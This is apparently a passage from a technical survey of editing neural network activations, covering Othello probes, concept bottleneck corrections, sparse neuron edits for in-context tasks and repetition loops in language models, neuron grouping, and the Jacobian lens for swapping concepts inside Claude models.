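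Every illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so any mistake adds at least 2 to the error. An average error of 0.12 therefore means the model's top predictions were exactly right on at least 94% of the edited boards, and an average of 0.06 means at least 97%. The results on impossible positions also rule out the explanation that the edits merely moved the model into states that had occurred in training.

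The same activations encode all 64 squares, so flipping one disc could disturb others. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding the probe's error on the remaining squares to the quantity they minimised. In a test that started one layer later, the average error was 0.22 without this term and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on its weight. The term had no clear benefit, perhaps because the edit did little damage to the other squares without it.

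### Linear probes on the same model

In the original experiments, the error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found instead that the board is represented linearly and that adding simple vectors to the activations is enough to steer the predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this works only if the probe codes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white.

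Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. The coding matters because a linear probe can read m directly, but no linear function can compute the product of two signs that vary independently.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested both codings on the released model:

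| Coding of each square | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 98.6% | 98.5% |

A predictor that uses where players have placed discs but ignores all flips is more accurate than the linear black-or-white probe. That probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model tracks the board, but the other coding gives strong evidence that it does.

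A linear probe also makes the edit simpler, because the researcher can add the same weight vector every time. *MetaOthello* (2026) added such vectors at each layer of transformers trained on more than one variant of Othello. The vector from a probe trained on ordinary Othello worked nearly as well for editing boards from a variant as the vector from the variant's own probe, even where the two were only moderately similar. The later layers evidently respond to something the two vectors share, so the details of a probe's direction needn't correspond to anything the network uses.

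### Probes trained with dropout

Networks often store the same information in several places, and the copied unit in the small network is an extreme case. Ordinary training gives a probe no reason to prefer the place that affects the output. In *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) proposed training the probe with dropout, which sets a random selection of its inputs to zero on each training example, so that the probe has to learn to use every copy. In the small network, such a probe would read both h2 and its copy, so an edit along the probe's gradient would raise both, and the network would answer B.

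Tucker and colleagues found evidence of this redundancy in one of their networks, which guided a moving agent around obstacles. They estimated how much information about nearby obstacles its 128-unit hidden state contained. Each half of the units contained about 0.7 nats (a unit of information, like the bit) and all 128 together contained about 0.8, so the halves shared about 0.6.

Dropout helped in some of their tests but not in others:

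- An image classifier with ten classes had an accuracy of about 51%. Telling it through a linear probe whether each image showed an animal or a vehicle raised this to 53%, and dropout raised it to 54%.
- In a simulated road junction, one car couldn't see the others, and only 86% of runs ended without a collision. Correcting the car's hidden state raised this above 99%, with no significant difference between dropout rates from 0 to 0.8. At a rate of 0.9 it was only 94%.
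- In a grid world, a "child" agent sent its location to a "parent" that had to find it. When the child's observation was wrong, the parent never succeeded. Edits raised the success rate to nearly 80%. Low dropout rates made brief edits less effective, while rates above 0.5 made them more effective than no dropout.

Dropout is therefore an easy but unreliable precaution. The gain for the image classifier was also small, even though the extra label rules out at least four of the ten classes. Edits with a two-layer probe worked much better than edits with a linear one, so the probe's form can matter as much as its training.

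### Networks with a unit for each concept

A concept bottleneck model needs no probe because training assigns each unit in one hidden layer to a named concept. For example, the first part of the network takes a picture of a bird and predicts a value between 0 and 1 for "black wing", "curved beak" and so on. The second part, the label predictor, identifies the species from these values alone. A person who can see that the wing is black can set that unit to 1 and rerun the label predictor. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports that such models were about as accurate as standard networks on two tasks.

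Checking concepts takes time, so it matters which ones the person checks first. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules. One of them uses the class Jacobian. If ĉ_i is the predicted value of concept i and z_j is the output for class j, the score is

s_i = Σ_j |ĉ_i × ∂z_j/∂ĉ_i|

This is the predicted value times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the concept's column of J. The table compares it with the alternatives. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes through the label predictor for 112 concepts, as in the bird data.

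| Rule | Corrects first the concept with | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 1 |
| Uncertainty | the predicted value nearest 0.5 | 1 |
| True error | the largest gap between predicted and true value | 1 |
| Value times gradient | the largest s_i | 3 |
| Expected change | the largest expected shift in the class probabilities | 226 |
| Expected certainty | the largest expected fall in the uncertainty about the class | 226 |

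The true-error rule can serve only as a benchmark for comparison, because it uses the true values that the person has yet to supply. The number of passes hardly matters in practice. Shin and colleagues put the human effort at about 0.7 seconds per concept and one pass through the label predictor at 0.03 milliseconds, so 226 passes take about 7 milliseconds.

Nearly all the rules beat random choice in nearly all the tests of single corrections. On the bird images, the uncertainty rule needed 12 corrections to halve the number of wrong answers, compared with 43 for random choice. With 20 corrections, the uncertainty rule lowered the error rate by more than 16 percentage points, while random choice lowered it by less than 4.

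When a person corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, the gradient rule did no better than random choice, but the uncertainty rule still helped. It halved the error after 7 of the 28 groups, while random choice needed 11. The best rule also depends on the data, since the expected-change rule did best on photographs of skin disease, though by a smaller margin.

### Why the gradient is the same for every image

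The label predictor in the bird experiments is a single linear layer, z = Wĉ + b, so J equals the weight matrix W for every image. The rule therefore multiplies each predicted value by a fixed number, the sum of the absolute weights leaving that concept's unit. Shin and colleagues use this to explain why the gradient rule gained little when many images shared a fixed number of corrections, while most rules did better by making more of those corrections on the difficult images.

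With a linear layer the first-order prediction is exact, so the problem is that the rule multiplies the gradient by the unit's predicted value. That product gives the effect of setting the unit to zero, but a correction moves the unit to its true value. Suppose two concepts are present, so their true values are 1, and the model predicts 0.95 and 0.45. If each has a total outgoing weight of 10, the rule scores them 9.5 and 4.5, so the person checks the first one first. Correcting it moves the logits by a total of only 0.5, whereas correcting the other moves them by 5.5. A concept that the model missed, with a predicted value near zero, would come last.

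A better multiplier is the expected size of the correction. If ĉ_i is a reliable probability, the correction will move the unit up by 1 − ĉ_i with probability ĉ_i, and down by ĉ_i with probability 1 − ĉ_i. Its expected size is therefore 2ĉ_i(1 − ĉ_i), which is largest at ĉ_i = 0.5. This is why uncertainty is such a good guide even though it doesn't depend on the weights. Multiplying the expected size by the total weight would take both uncertainty and the weights into account.

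In simulated data, the gradient rule worked best when most concepts were absent and only a few determined the class. It became less effective as the share of absent concepts approached one half.

### Doubts about the correct value

Correcting every concept reduced the error on the bird images to zero, but this result depends on how researchers prepare the labels. They usually take a majority vote within each species and give every picture of that species the same concept values, so supplying the "correct" concepts comes close to supplying the species. When Shin and colleagues used each picture's own labels instead, corrections chosen at random or by uncertainty no longer reduced the error.

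*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species labels in the same bird dataset agreed with the labels for individual pictures in only about 82% of cases. Causes of the disagreement include parts of the bird that a picture doesn't show, variation within a species, and mistakes by the one person who labelled each picture. The paper's best classifier trained on the individual labels identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with more than 70% for typical concept models.

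Setting a concept to its true value can therefore make the model's prediction worse. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones. With majority-vote labels, the model correctly identifies a black tern with white underparts only if the concept for underpart color has the wrong value, black. Another common practice is to set a concept to zero when the relevant part of the bird isn't visible. When Shin and colleagues did this to pictures whose concepts the model had already predicted perfectly, the error rose to more than seven times its original level.

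Corrections generally worked best when the label predictor had been trained on true concept values. A predictor trained on the first part's imperfect predictions learns to map those predictions to labels, so replacing one with the true value may produce a wrong label. On the skin photographs, corrections to models trained this way increased the average error. Even the model trained on true values still had an error of about 29% on these photographs after a person had corrected every concept, probably because the 22 concepts omit information needed for the diagnosis.

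### Models that bypass their concepts

A correction can also fail because the answer depends on something other than the concept values. Concept embedding models give each concept a whole vector as well as a single score, and the vector can hold information that the concept's name doesn't cover. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025, revised 2026) corrected the concepts in several models and measured the gain in accuracy. On bird images, a concept embedding model gained less than a standard bottleneck model. When they set all concepts to wrong values, the embedding model also lost less accuracy than a bottleneck model whose training had encouraged a separate group of internal filters for each concept. Results on animals and faces were similar.

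A model that bypasses its concepts would behave this way. Huang and colleagues describe their results as consistent with bypassing but not as a direct measurement of it. Each result comes from a single training run.

Saralajew and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a linear classifier to identify the species from a model's concept scores alone and compared its accuracy with the full model's. A concept embedding model trained on species labels reached 76.9%, while the classifier using its scores reached only 69.7%. With labels for individual pictures, the full model reached 67.5% and the classifier 52.2%. A classifier given the internal vectors recovered nearly all of the missing accuracy, so those vectors held the extra information. For a standard bottleneck model, the gaps were 3.6 and 1.0 percentage points, and differences in training may account for part of these gaps.

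They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, this changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases but lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone monitoring the scores would have had little indication that the evidence was gone.

In some newer models the answer passes through the concept units, but the units' names are irrelevant. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that if one matrix turns image features into concepts and a second turns concepts into classes, the two multiply into a single linear classifier. Such models scored over 85% on a dataset with 100 image classes even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) similarly reports 90% accuracy on ten image classes with 64 random concepts. Changing one of these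 units still shifts the logits by exactly the amount J predicts, but a person has no correct value to set it to. Tapli and colleagues recommend putting a ReLU layer before the concepts, which prevents the two matrices from merging.

Corrections can also do nothing because the edit is almost zero. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several models on a synthetic task about robots in which the true concepts are known exactly. Corrections made most models more accurate when the list of concepts was good, but could make them less accurate when an automatic method had produced the list. One model replaces a corrected concept's vector with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Training had left these two vectors nearly identical for concepts the model can't recognise in images, so correcting those concepts scarcely changed the activations.

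## Changing a few neurons in language models

For most behaviours people want from a language model, nobody knows what value any hidden unit should have. Researchers can still rank neurons by gradient, change the highest-ranked ones and test whether the model's behaviour changes as intended. Editing a handful of neurons often works, but the best edits have rarely come from the ranking alone.

### Replacing ten examples with 64 neurons

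A language model that receives only the question "Ecuador" can't know that the answer should be a capital city. Ten worked examples in the prompt, each pairing a country with its capital, make the task clear. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, tried to get the same result by editing neurons. Their neurons are the individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads at the last token position, whereas most other studies of this kind edit neurons in the MLP blocks. The method has four steps:

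1. Run the model on 100 prompts with ten examples and 100 prompts with none, and average each neuron's activation over each set. Call the difference between the two averages a′.
2. On the prompts without examples, compute the average gradient g of the correct token's logit, using the relevance-modified backward pass that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested.
3. Multiply g by a′ for each neuron and select the n neurons with the highest products.
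4. Add s × a′ to each selected neuron, where the scale s starts at 1. Adjust the scales in up to 50 steps to make the correct answers more probable, recomputing the gradient as the edit changes. At most n scales may differ from zero, but a neuron can drop out and another can take its place.

The first three steps amount to attribution patching with an average over many prompts as the reference. In the fourth step, Ernst and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy loss instead of maximising the correct token's logit, because an edit that raises that logit could also raise many others and leave the answer unchanged. The finished edit adds the same numbers on every input.

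They tested 12 tasks. In six, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, as when the model has to name a country's capital or translate an English word into French. In the other six, the model has to pick a word from a list of three, such as the only fruit among animals. The three models have between 69,632 and 147,456 attention neurons of this kind, so 64 neurons are less than 0.1% of the total. The table shows average accuracy in percent on questions held back for testing. An answer counts as correct if its first token is right.

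| Edit | Llama 3.2 3B, new answer | Qwen3 8B, new answer | Gemma 3 4B, new answer | Llama, word from list | Qwen, word from list | Gemma, word from list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 1 | 28 | 3 | 12 |
| Function vector at its best layer | 57 | 33 | – | 63 | 43 | – |
| 64 neurons, ordinary gradient, no refinement | 65 | 59 | 74 | 56 | 51 | 78 |
| 64 neurons, modified gradient, no refinement | 66 | 53 | 72 | 73 | 65 | 74 |
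| 64 neurons, modified gradient, refined | 89 | 87 | 86 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| 2,560 to 4,096 neurons, modified gradient, refined | 90 | 89 | 89 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

A function vector is a dense steering vector made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads, and it changes the whole residual stream. The refined edits beat it by 32 to 55 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from training, since the refinement fits its scales to correct answers and a function vector is only an average. But even before refinement, when they shared a single scale, 64 neurons chosen with the modified gradient beat the function vector in all four comparisons.

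Refinement raised accuracy by 14 to 34 points in all six columns. The modified gradient was less reliable. Without refinement, it clearly helped Llama and Qwen pick words from lists, but it lowered accuracy in three of the columns.

The refined edits often matched the accuracy of prompts with ten examples. Between 1 and 64 neurons were typically enough, and many tasks needed only 4 to 32. Ernst and colleagues could confine edits of 64 or more neurons to one layer, a third of the way through the model, without losing much accuracy, but smaller edits worked much better when spread over several layers.

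The method had to change more neurons for longer texts. In the AxBench benchmark, another language model judges whether a response includes a given concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The method roughly matched recent dense methods on this benchmark when it could change as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Limiting it to 1,024 neurons had little effect on the score, but smaller sets lowered it.

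Many of these neurons were not specific to one concept. Ernst and colleagues examined edits for 150 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, each changing 256 neurons, and found 81 neurons that each appeared in more than 80% of the edits. On average, these 81 neurons made up at least a quarter of an edit. Edits for related concepts tended to share more neurons than edits for unrelated ones.

### Neurons that interact

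To find errors in the first ranking, Ernst and colleagues also sampled neurons from the 16 with the highest predicted effects for English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2 and changed them one at a time. Changing some of these neurons lowered the correct answer's logit. The logit also didn't change linearly with the size of the edit, and the best size differed between neurons even after scaling by a′.

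They then changed pairs of neurons from different layers. How much one neuron helped depended on how much they had changed the other, and changing the two by different amounts worked best. They measured this on one task in one model, but such interactions are a general problem.

In the small network, raising h3 by 3 improves B's margin over A by 10, and lowering h1 by 2 improves it by 4. Making both edits improves it by only 10, because raising h3 switches off u1, and h1 affects the answer only through u1. The edit to h3 changes the entry for h1 in the margin gradient from −2 to zero.

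Edits can also strengthen each other. Ernst and colleagues give the example of a model that sends its input x down two paths and multiplies the results to output x². If one edit adds δ1 before the paths split and another adds δ2 to one path, together they change the output by the sum of their separate effects plus δ1δ2. When x, δ1 and δ2 are all 1, the separate effects are 3 and 1, and the joint effect is 5. Attention produces such products throughout a transformer.

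A single ranking scores each neuron as if all the others stayed unchanged. It can select several neurons that have the same effect, and it can miss a neuron that becomes useful only after another has changed. Recomputing the gradient during the edit addresses both problems. A substantial share of the neurons in the sets refined this way were not among those ranked highest at first. The refined edits were not consistently larger in total than the unrefined ones, so size alone doesn't explain their advantage.

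A smaller experiment, discussed in the comments on the LessWrong post *do we need sparsity afterall*, had the same limit. It ranked neurons by activation difference times gradient, and changing about five neurons in a late layer was sometimes enough to change the model's decision. Changing more neurons worked less well, which the experiment's author attributes to the neurons' effects no longer adding up once the edit is too large for the gradient to be accurate.

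### Learning the set without a ranking

Researchers can skip the ranking and learn which units to change together with their new values. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, did this on an LSTM with 1,300 hidden units. A mask m contains a 1 for each unit to change and a 0 for each unit to leave alone, and a vector b contains the replacement values:

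ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training adjusts m and b to make the target word more probable than the word the model would otherwise predict, while limiting the number of ones in m. Because a choice between 0 and 1 has no derivative, De Cao and colleagues let the entries of m take values in between during training and push them towards 0 or 1. Another loss term penalises changes to the model's other predictions.

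The method can reverse the number of a verb and change the pronoun that follows a profession. Editing the LSTM only when it read the subject required changing about five units for verbs, with a success rate of 88.8%, and six for pronouns, with a success rate of 95.8%. Editing it at every word required changing only about three units and succeeded in 99.3% of cases for verbs and 100% for pronouns, but it disturbed other predictions more. For verbs, the penalty reduced this disturbance, measured by KL divergence, from 0.208 to 0.075.

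Learning the set of units directly still gave different sets in different runs. Over 25 training runs on verbs, the method chose three units every time and three others in only 32% to 56% of runs. An earlier study that set units to zero one at a time had already found one unit from each group. Unlike that search, a learned mask can find units that matter only in combination.

### Repetition loops

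Some behaviours unfold over hundreds of tokens, so a gradient at one token may be a poor guide to which units to change. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied one such failure in Google's Gemma 4 models. When asked to list all 88 constellations, one model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. In other cases a model repeated a short phrase until it reached the length limit.

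They recorded a text that ended in a loop and scored the neurons in selected MLP layers by

s_j = −Σ_p a_j(p) × ∂log P(t)/∂a_j(p)

where a_j(p) is the neuron's activation at position p and P(t) is the probability of the token that continues the loop. This is the gradient times the change to zero, added up over positions. A negative score means that removing the neuron should make the loop less likely.

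Lazaridis and colleagues made their edits permanent by multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by a constant, which has the same effect as multiplying its activation by that constant at every token. For the 26B model, which sends each token through a few of its many small networks, called experts, they switched off whole experts instead.

The edits were chosen using 128 texts per model, generated from eight prompts with eight random seeds each, with the model's written reasoning on and off. They were then tested on 96 texts generated from six new prompts with new seeds. The table shows how many texts contained loops before and after each edit, and the largest drop in score on any of five general benchmarks.

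| Model | Edit | Loops in 128 selection texts | Loops in 96 new texts | Largest benchmark fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron × −1 | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 | 2.6 |
| E2B | 1 neuron × −0.8, another × 3 | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 0.74 |
| E4B | 3 neurons set to zero | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 0.86 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons set to zero | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 0.37 |
| 26B | 3 experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | 0.86 |

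The one-neuron edit removed every loop from the texts used to choose it, but on new texts it prevented five loops and caused three others. The two-neuron edit prevented more loops but had side effects that didn't show up in the benchmarks. With reasoning on, 33 of 48 new answers ended naturally, down from 44 before the edit, and the lists contained fewer distinct items. The evidence is strongest for E4B, where the edit did better than all five random edits of the same size and kind, with reasoning on or off. The 26B edit did no better than random ones.

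All the loops in the new texts came from four prompts that reworded earlier ones, so the test provides little evidence about other tasks. When Lazaridis and colleagues gave the 31B model more space on difficult lists, the edit made exact repetition rarer, but the model more often corrected itself endlessly. Of 48 answers, 10 ended naturally, down from 16 before the edit, since removing a loop doesn't supply the facts the model lacks.

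Lazaridis and colleagues recorded several loops in E4B and 31B and scored the neurons separately for each loop. Even for loops on the same prompt, the rank correlation between their scores averaged only 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B. They therefore used the scores only to suggest candidates, and chose the final edits by generating complete texts and counting loops.

For E2B, Lazaridis and colleagues used such tests even to choose the layer. Three steps in layers 13 to 15 produced the repeated word, and switching off any of them cut its probability from 0.99997 to below 0.02. But removing neurons from layer 15 made the model settle on a different constellation. They tried edits in every layer from 8 to 20 and found the effective neuron in layer 10. Setting the three most suspect neurons in that layer to zero left four loops, so they reversed the sign of the leading neuron.

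They attribute the success of layer 10 to tiny effects that add up across tokens, because setting the neuron to zero at a looping position changed the repeated word's probability by less than 0.0001. This explanation is plausible, but the measurement is weak evidence for it. When a probability is 0.99997, the word's logit can fall by 1.4 relative to the others while the probability changes by less than 0.0001. For the same reason, positions where the model is confident hardly affect the score. Using a logit margin instead would correct this.

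In another model, Qwen3.5-4B, training removed more loops than reversing neurons did. Reversing 100 neurons reduced the number of texts with loops from 181 to 104 out of 400, while training the model to prefer non-repeating text reduced it to zero. Training had a smaller advantage in the number of texts that ended naturally, which rose from 95 to 166 with the edit and to 189 with training.

### Groups of neurons

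If several neurons do the same job, it makes sense to change them together. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons automatically by their gradients. They first select the MLP neurons with the largest activation times gradient on each prompt, using the relevance-modified backward pass. They then describe each neuron by two lists of numbers:

- how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation
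- how much the neuron contributes to each of the highest output logits, which is its activation times the entries in its column of J

Two neurons count as similar only if both lists are similar, and a clustering algorithm groups neurons by this similarity. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the logits in opposite directions therefore end up in different groups. This matters for editing, because changing them together would partly cancel their effects. A language model then writes a label for each group.

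Arora and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. They set one group of neurons at a time to zero:

| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "not southern capitals" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

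The results are consistent with the model answering in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. When the group of neurons for capitals is set to zero, the model outputs the state instead of its capital. Without the group that links Dallas to Texas, its prediction of the state becomes uncertain, but "Austin" remains the top answer, so other neurons must carry some of the same information. Setting most of the other groups to zero had little effect on the answer.

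A second test shows that a plausible label can mislead someone choosing which neurons to change. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that led the same model to give dangerous medical advice in 28% of its answers. Setting a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised the rate to 88%, as the label suggests. But setting a group labelled "medication safety deflection" to zero lowered the rate to 0%, and doubling that group's activations raised it to 38%.

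Correlations were no better at predicting the effects of edits. Arora and colleagues correlated each group's contribution with the rate of dangerous answers over about 150 variants of the prompt. The sign of the correlation correctly predicts the effect of setting the group to zero for only two of the five groups in their main table. The gradient helped them form the groups, but they had to make each edit to learn how it affected whole answers.

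### Is a neuron a sensible thing to change?

Changing a neuron affects everything the model uses it for. Many interpretability researchers have held that most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so an edit meant for one concept would also affect the others. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes such mixing as widespread. This view led researchers to train sparse autoencoders and edit the features these produce. A feature usually corresponds to a direction across many neurons, so changing one feature means making small changes to a large part of a layer.

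In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the view that neurons mix features arbitrarily in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers had long cited as evidence for this view a well-known neuron in an early image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata found that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. Under this interpretation, the neuron detects pointed shapes.

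In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The distinction between poles matters for edits that reverse a neuron's sign, like the one in Gemma 4 E2B. If the two poles have different jobs, reversing the sign cancels the neuron's usual effect and also gives later layers a value that normally goes with the other job.

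Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a single meaning for a neuron. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The model is the same, so the change must come from the tools and the standard. *I Can See Everything*, on the blog thezvi, warns against treating the difference between the 1.7% and a 90% figure as a like-for-like improvement. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and also worries about what neurons do in combination. The same worry applies to changing neurons, because a clear description of each one isn't enough to predict how two edits will interact.

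Researchers at Anthropic found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This is encouraging for changing a neuron on a single text, which disturbs only what the neuron is doing there. It is less reassuring for permanent changes, which also affect every other text where the neuron is active.

Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from MLP neurons are about as small as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. Researchers who want to change only a few units can therefore edit neurons directly, without training a sparse autoencoder or introducing its errors.

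Changing highly ranked neurons can also have small off-target effects. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning. They replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with values from an altered problem and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. These edits damage abilities and don't produce a chosen answer, but they suggest that a gradient ranking can find neurons with fairly specific uses. They also show that an edit for one task may harm closely related tasks.

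There is less reason to treat single neurons as meaningful units in the attention outputs that Ernst and colleagues edit. Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinear function, which distinguishes its axis from other directions. A head's output passes only through a linear map before reaching the residual stream. Rotating the output's axes and compensating in the weights that follow would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but an edit to one attention neuron would generally become an edit to all 128 or 256 neurons in that head. A 64-neuron edit can therefore succeed without each of those neurons having its own meaning.

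## The Jacobian averaged over many texts

Shafran and Geva found that a gradient computed on one text can be a poor guide to the next. If a direction had a similar effect in most texts, researchers could compute it once and reuse it. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method for finding such directions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used it to replace one concept with another inside Claude models, and the models' answers often changed to match the new concept.

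### Building the lens

Take the residual stream h at one layer and one token position p. A small change there alters the residual stream after the last layer, both at p and at later positions, because attention carries information forward. For each position q from p onwards, the derivatives form a square matrix, with one row and one column for each dimension of the residual stream. The lens averages these matrices:

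A = average over texts, p and q ≥ p of ∂h_final(q) / ∂h(p)

Each layer has its own A. The product WA, where W is the output weights, has one row per token in the vocabulary. Apart from the normalisation that the model applies just before W, WA is a class Jacobian averaged over many texts and positions. The row for "France" is the direction in which a small change at this layer most increases, on average, the score of "France" now or later in the text.

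Researchers read an activation by multiplying it by the averaged Jacobian A, applying the model's normalisation and output weights W, and listing the tokens with the highest scores. They edit activations using the rows of WA directly.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, from material similar to the model's training data. Each text takes one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream, and every pass covers all layers at once. This takes a lot of computation, but only once per model. In their tests, ten texts were enough to beat the two older lenses, and adding more brought modest gains.

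### What the average keeps

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. A small push towards France raises the logit of "Paris", so on this prompt the gradient for "Paris" points partly towards France. In a text about wine exports, the same push might raise the logit of "Bordeaux" instead. Across many texts, a push towards France also makes the word "France" itself more likely to appear sooner or later. Averaging is meant to keep this shared effect and cancel the effects that depend on how a particular text uses the concept.

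Whether the cancellation works depends on how consistent the effects are. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, write the average effect of a direction v of length 1 as a product of three numbers:

|Av| = a × r_position × r_text

- a is the average size of v's effect on the final residual stream.
- r_position is the share of this effect that survives averaging over later positions in the same text.
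- r_text is the share of the remainder that survives averaging over texts.

Both shares lie between 0 and 1. If v has an effect of size 10 in every text, but the effect in half of the texts is in the opposite direction to the effect in the other half, r_text is zero. The lens then misses v, even though editing with v would strongly change the output on any one text.

An average can also be wrong for every input. The small network's derivatives of 1 and 5 averaged to 3, which is correct for neither input. Ostrow and colleagues found a similar mismatch in four open language models, where the singular values of the averaged Jacobian differed visibly from those of the individual ones. The lens is therefore a reasonable source of reusable directions but a poor way to predict the logits on a particular prompt, which still requires the Jacobian at that prompt.

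They also prove that a direction the lens selects can account for any share of the variation in the activations, however small. This fits what Gurnee and colleagues measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where combinations of about 25 lens directions never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

An older method, the logit lens, skips the later layers and multiplies the activation directly by W, which is equivalent to replacing A with the identity matrix. It works fairly well in late layers, since the residual stream carries much of its content to the output unchanged, but earlier layers may represent the same concept in a different direction. In Sonnet 4.5, the cosine between the two methods' directions for the same token was close to zero in the first third of the layers, reached about 0.7 a little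 past the middle and approached 1 at the end.

Another alternative, the tuned lens, fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts the next token better than the Jacobian lens does, which is a drawback for someone who wants to edit an intermediate step in the model's reasoning. On one prompt where the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" above "Mars" from 38% of the way through the network.

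Much of the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from including later positions. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda points out that versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests. Later positions can help because a model that reads "Michael Jordan" may retrieve "basketball" at once, even though that word can't plausibly come next.

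### Swapping two coordinates

The main edit exchanges one concept for another. To replace France with China at a given layer and position:

1. Take the two lens directions, v_s for the source token "France" and v_t for the target token "China".
2. Find the numbers c_s and c_t for which c_s v_s + c_t v_t comes as close as possible to the activation h.
3. Exchange the two numbers.
4. Write the result back: h′ = h + (c_t − c_s) v_s + (c_s − c_t) v_t.

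For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2.6, 0.8, 5). The coordinates are c_s = 2 and c_t = 1, because 2v_s + v_t = (2.6, 0.8, 0). Exchanging them gives v_s + 2v_t = (2.2, 1.6, 0), so the edited activation is (2.2, 1.6, 5). The third entry stays at 5 because the third axis is at right angles to both v_s and v_t.

Gurnee and colleagues usually make the swap at every token position and over a range of middle layers. They don't need a gradient for the text they are editing or a target value for any logit.

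The formula in step 4 simplifies to h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s). If France is barely present in the activation, both coordinates are likely to be small and the swap changes almost nothing. The swap can also affect other concepts. A model has more tokens than dimensions, so the other tokens' directions can't all be at right angles to the two being swapped, and many of their lens scores will change.

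### Changing an unspoken step

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the animal before it can give the number, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers even though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 questions with one unspoken step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

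These swaps might change the answer directly, for example if the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8". To check this, the same study also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each edit worked. Swapping the unspoken concept worked in earlier layers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the concept. But in Nanda's reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two edits were about equally effective on some prompts, so this evidence may not hold for every question or model.

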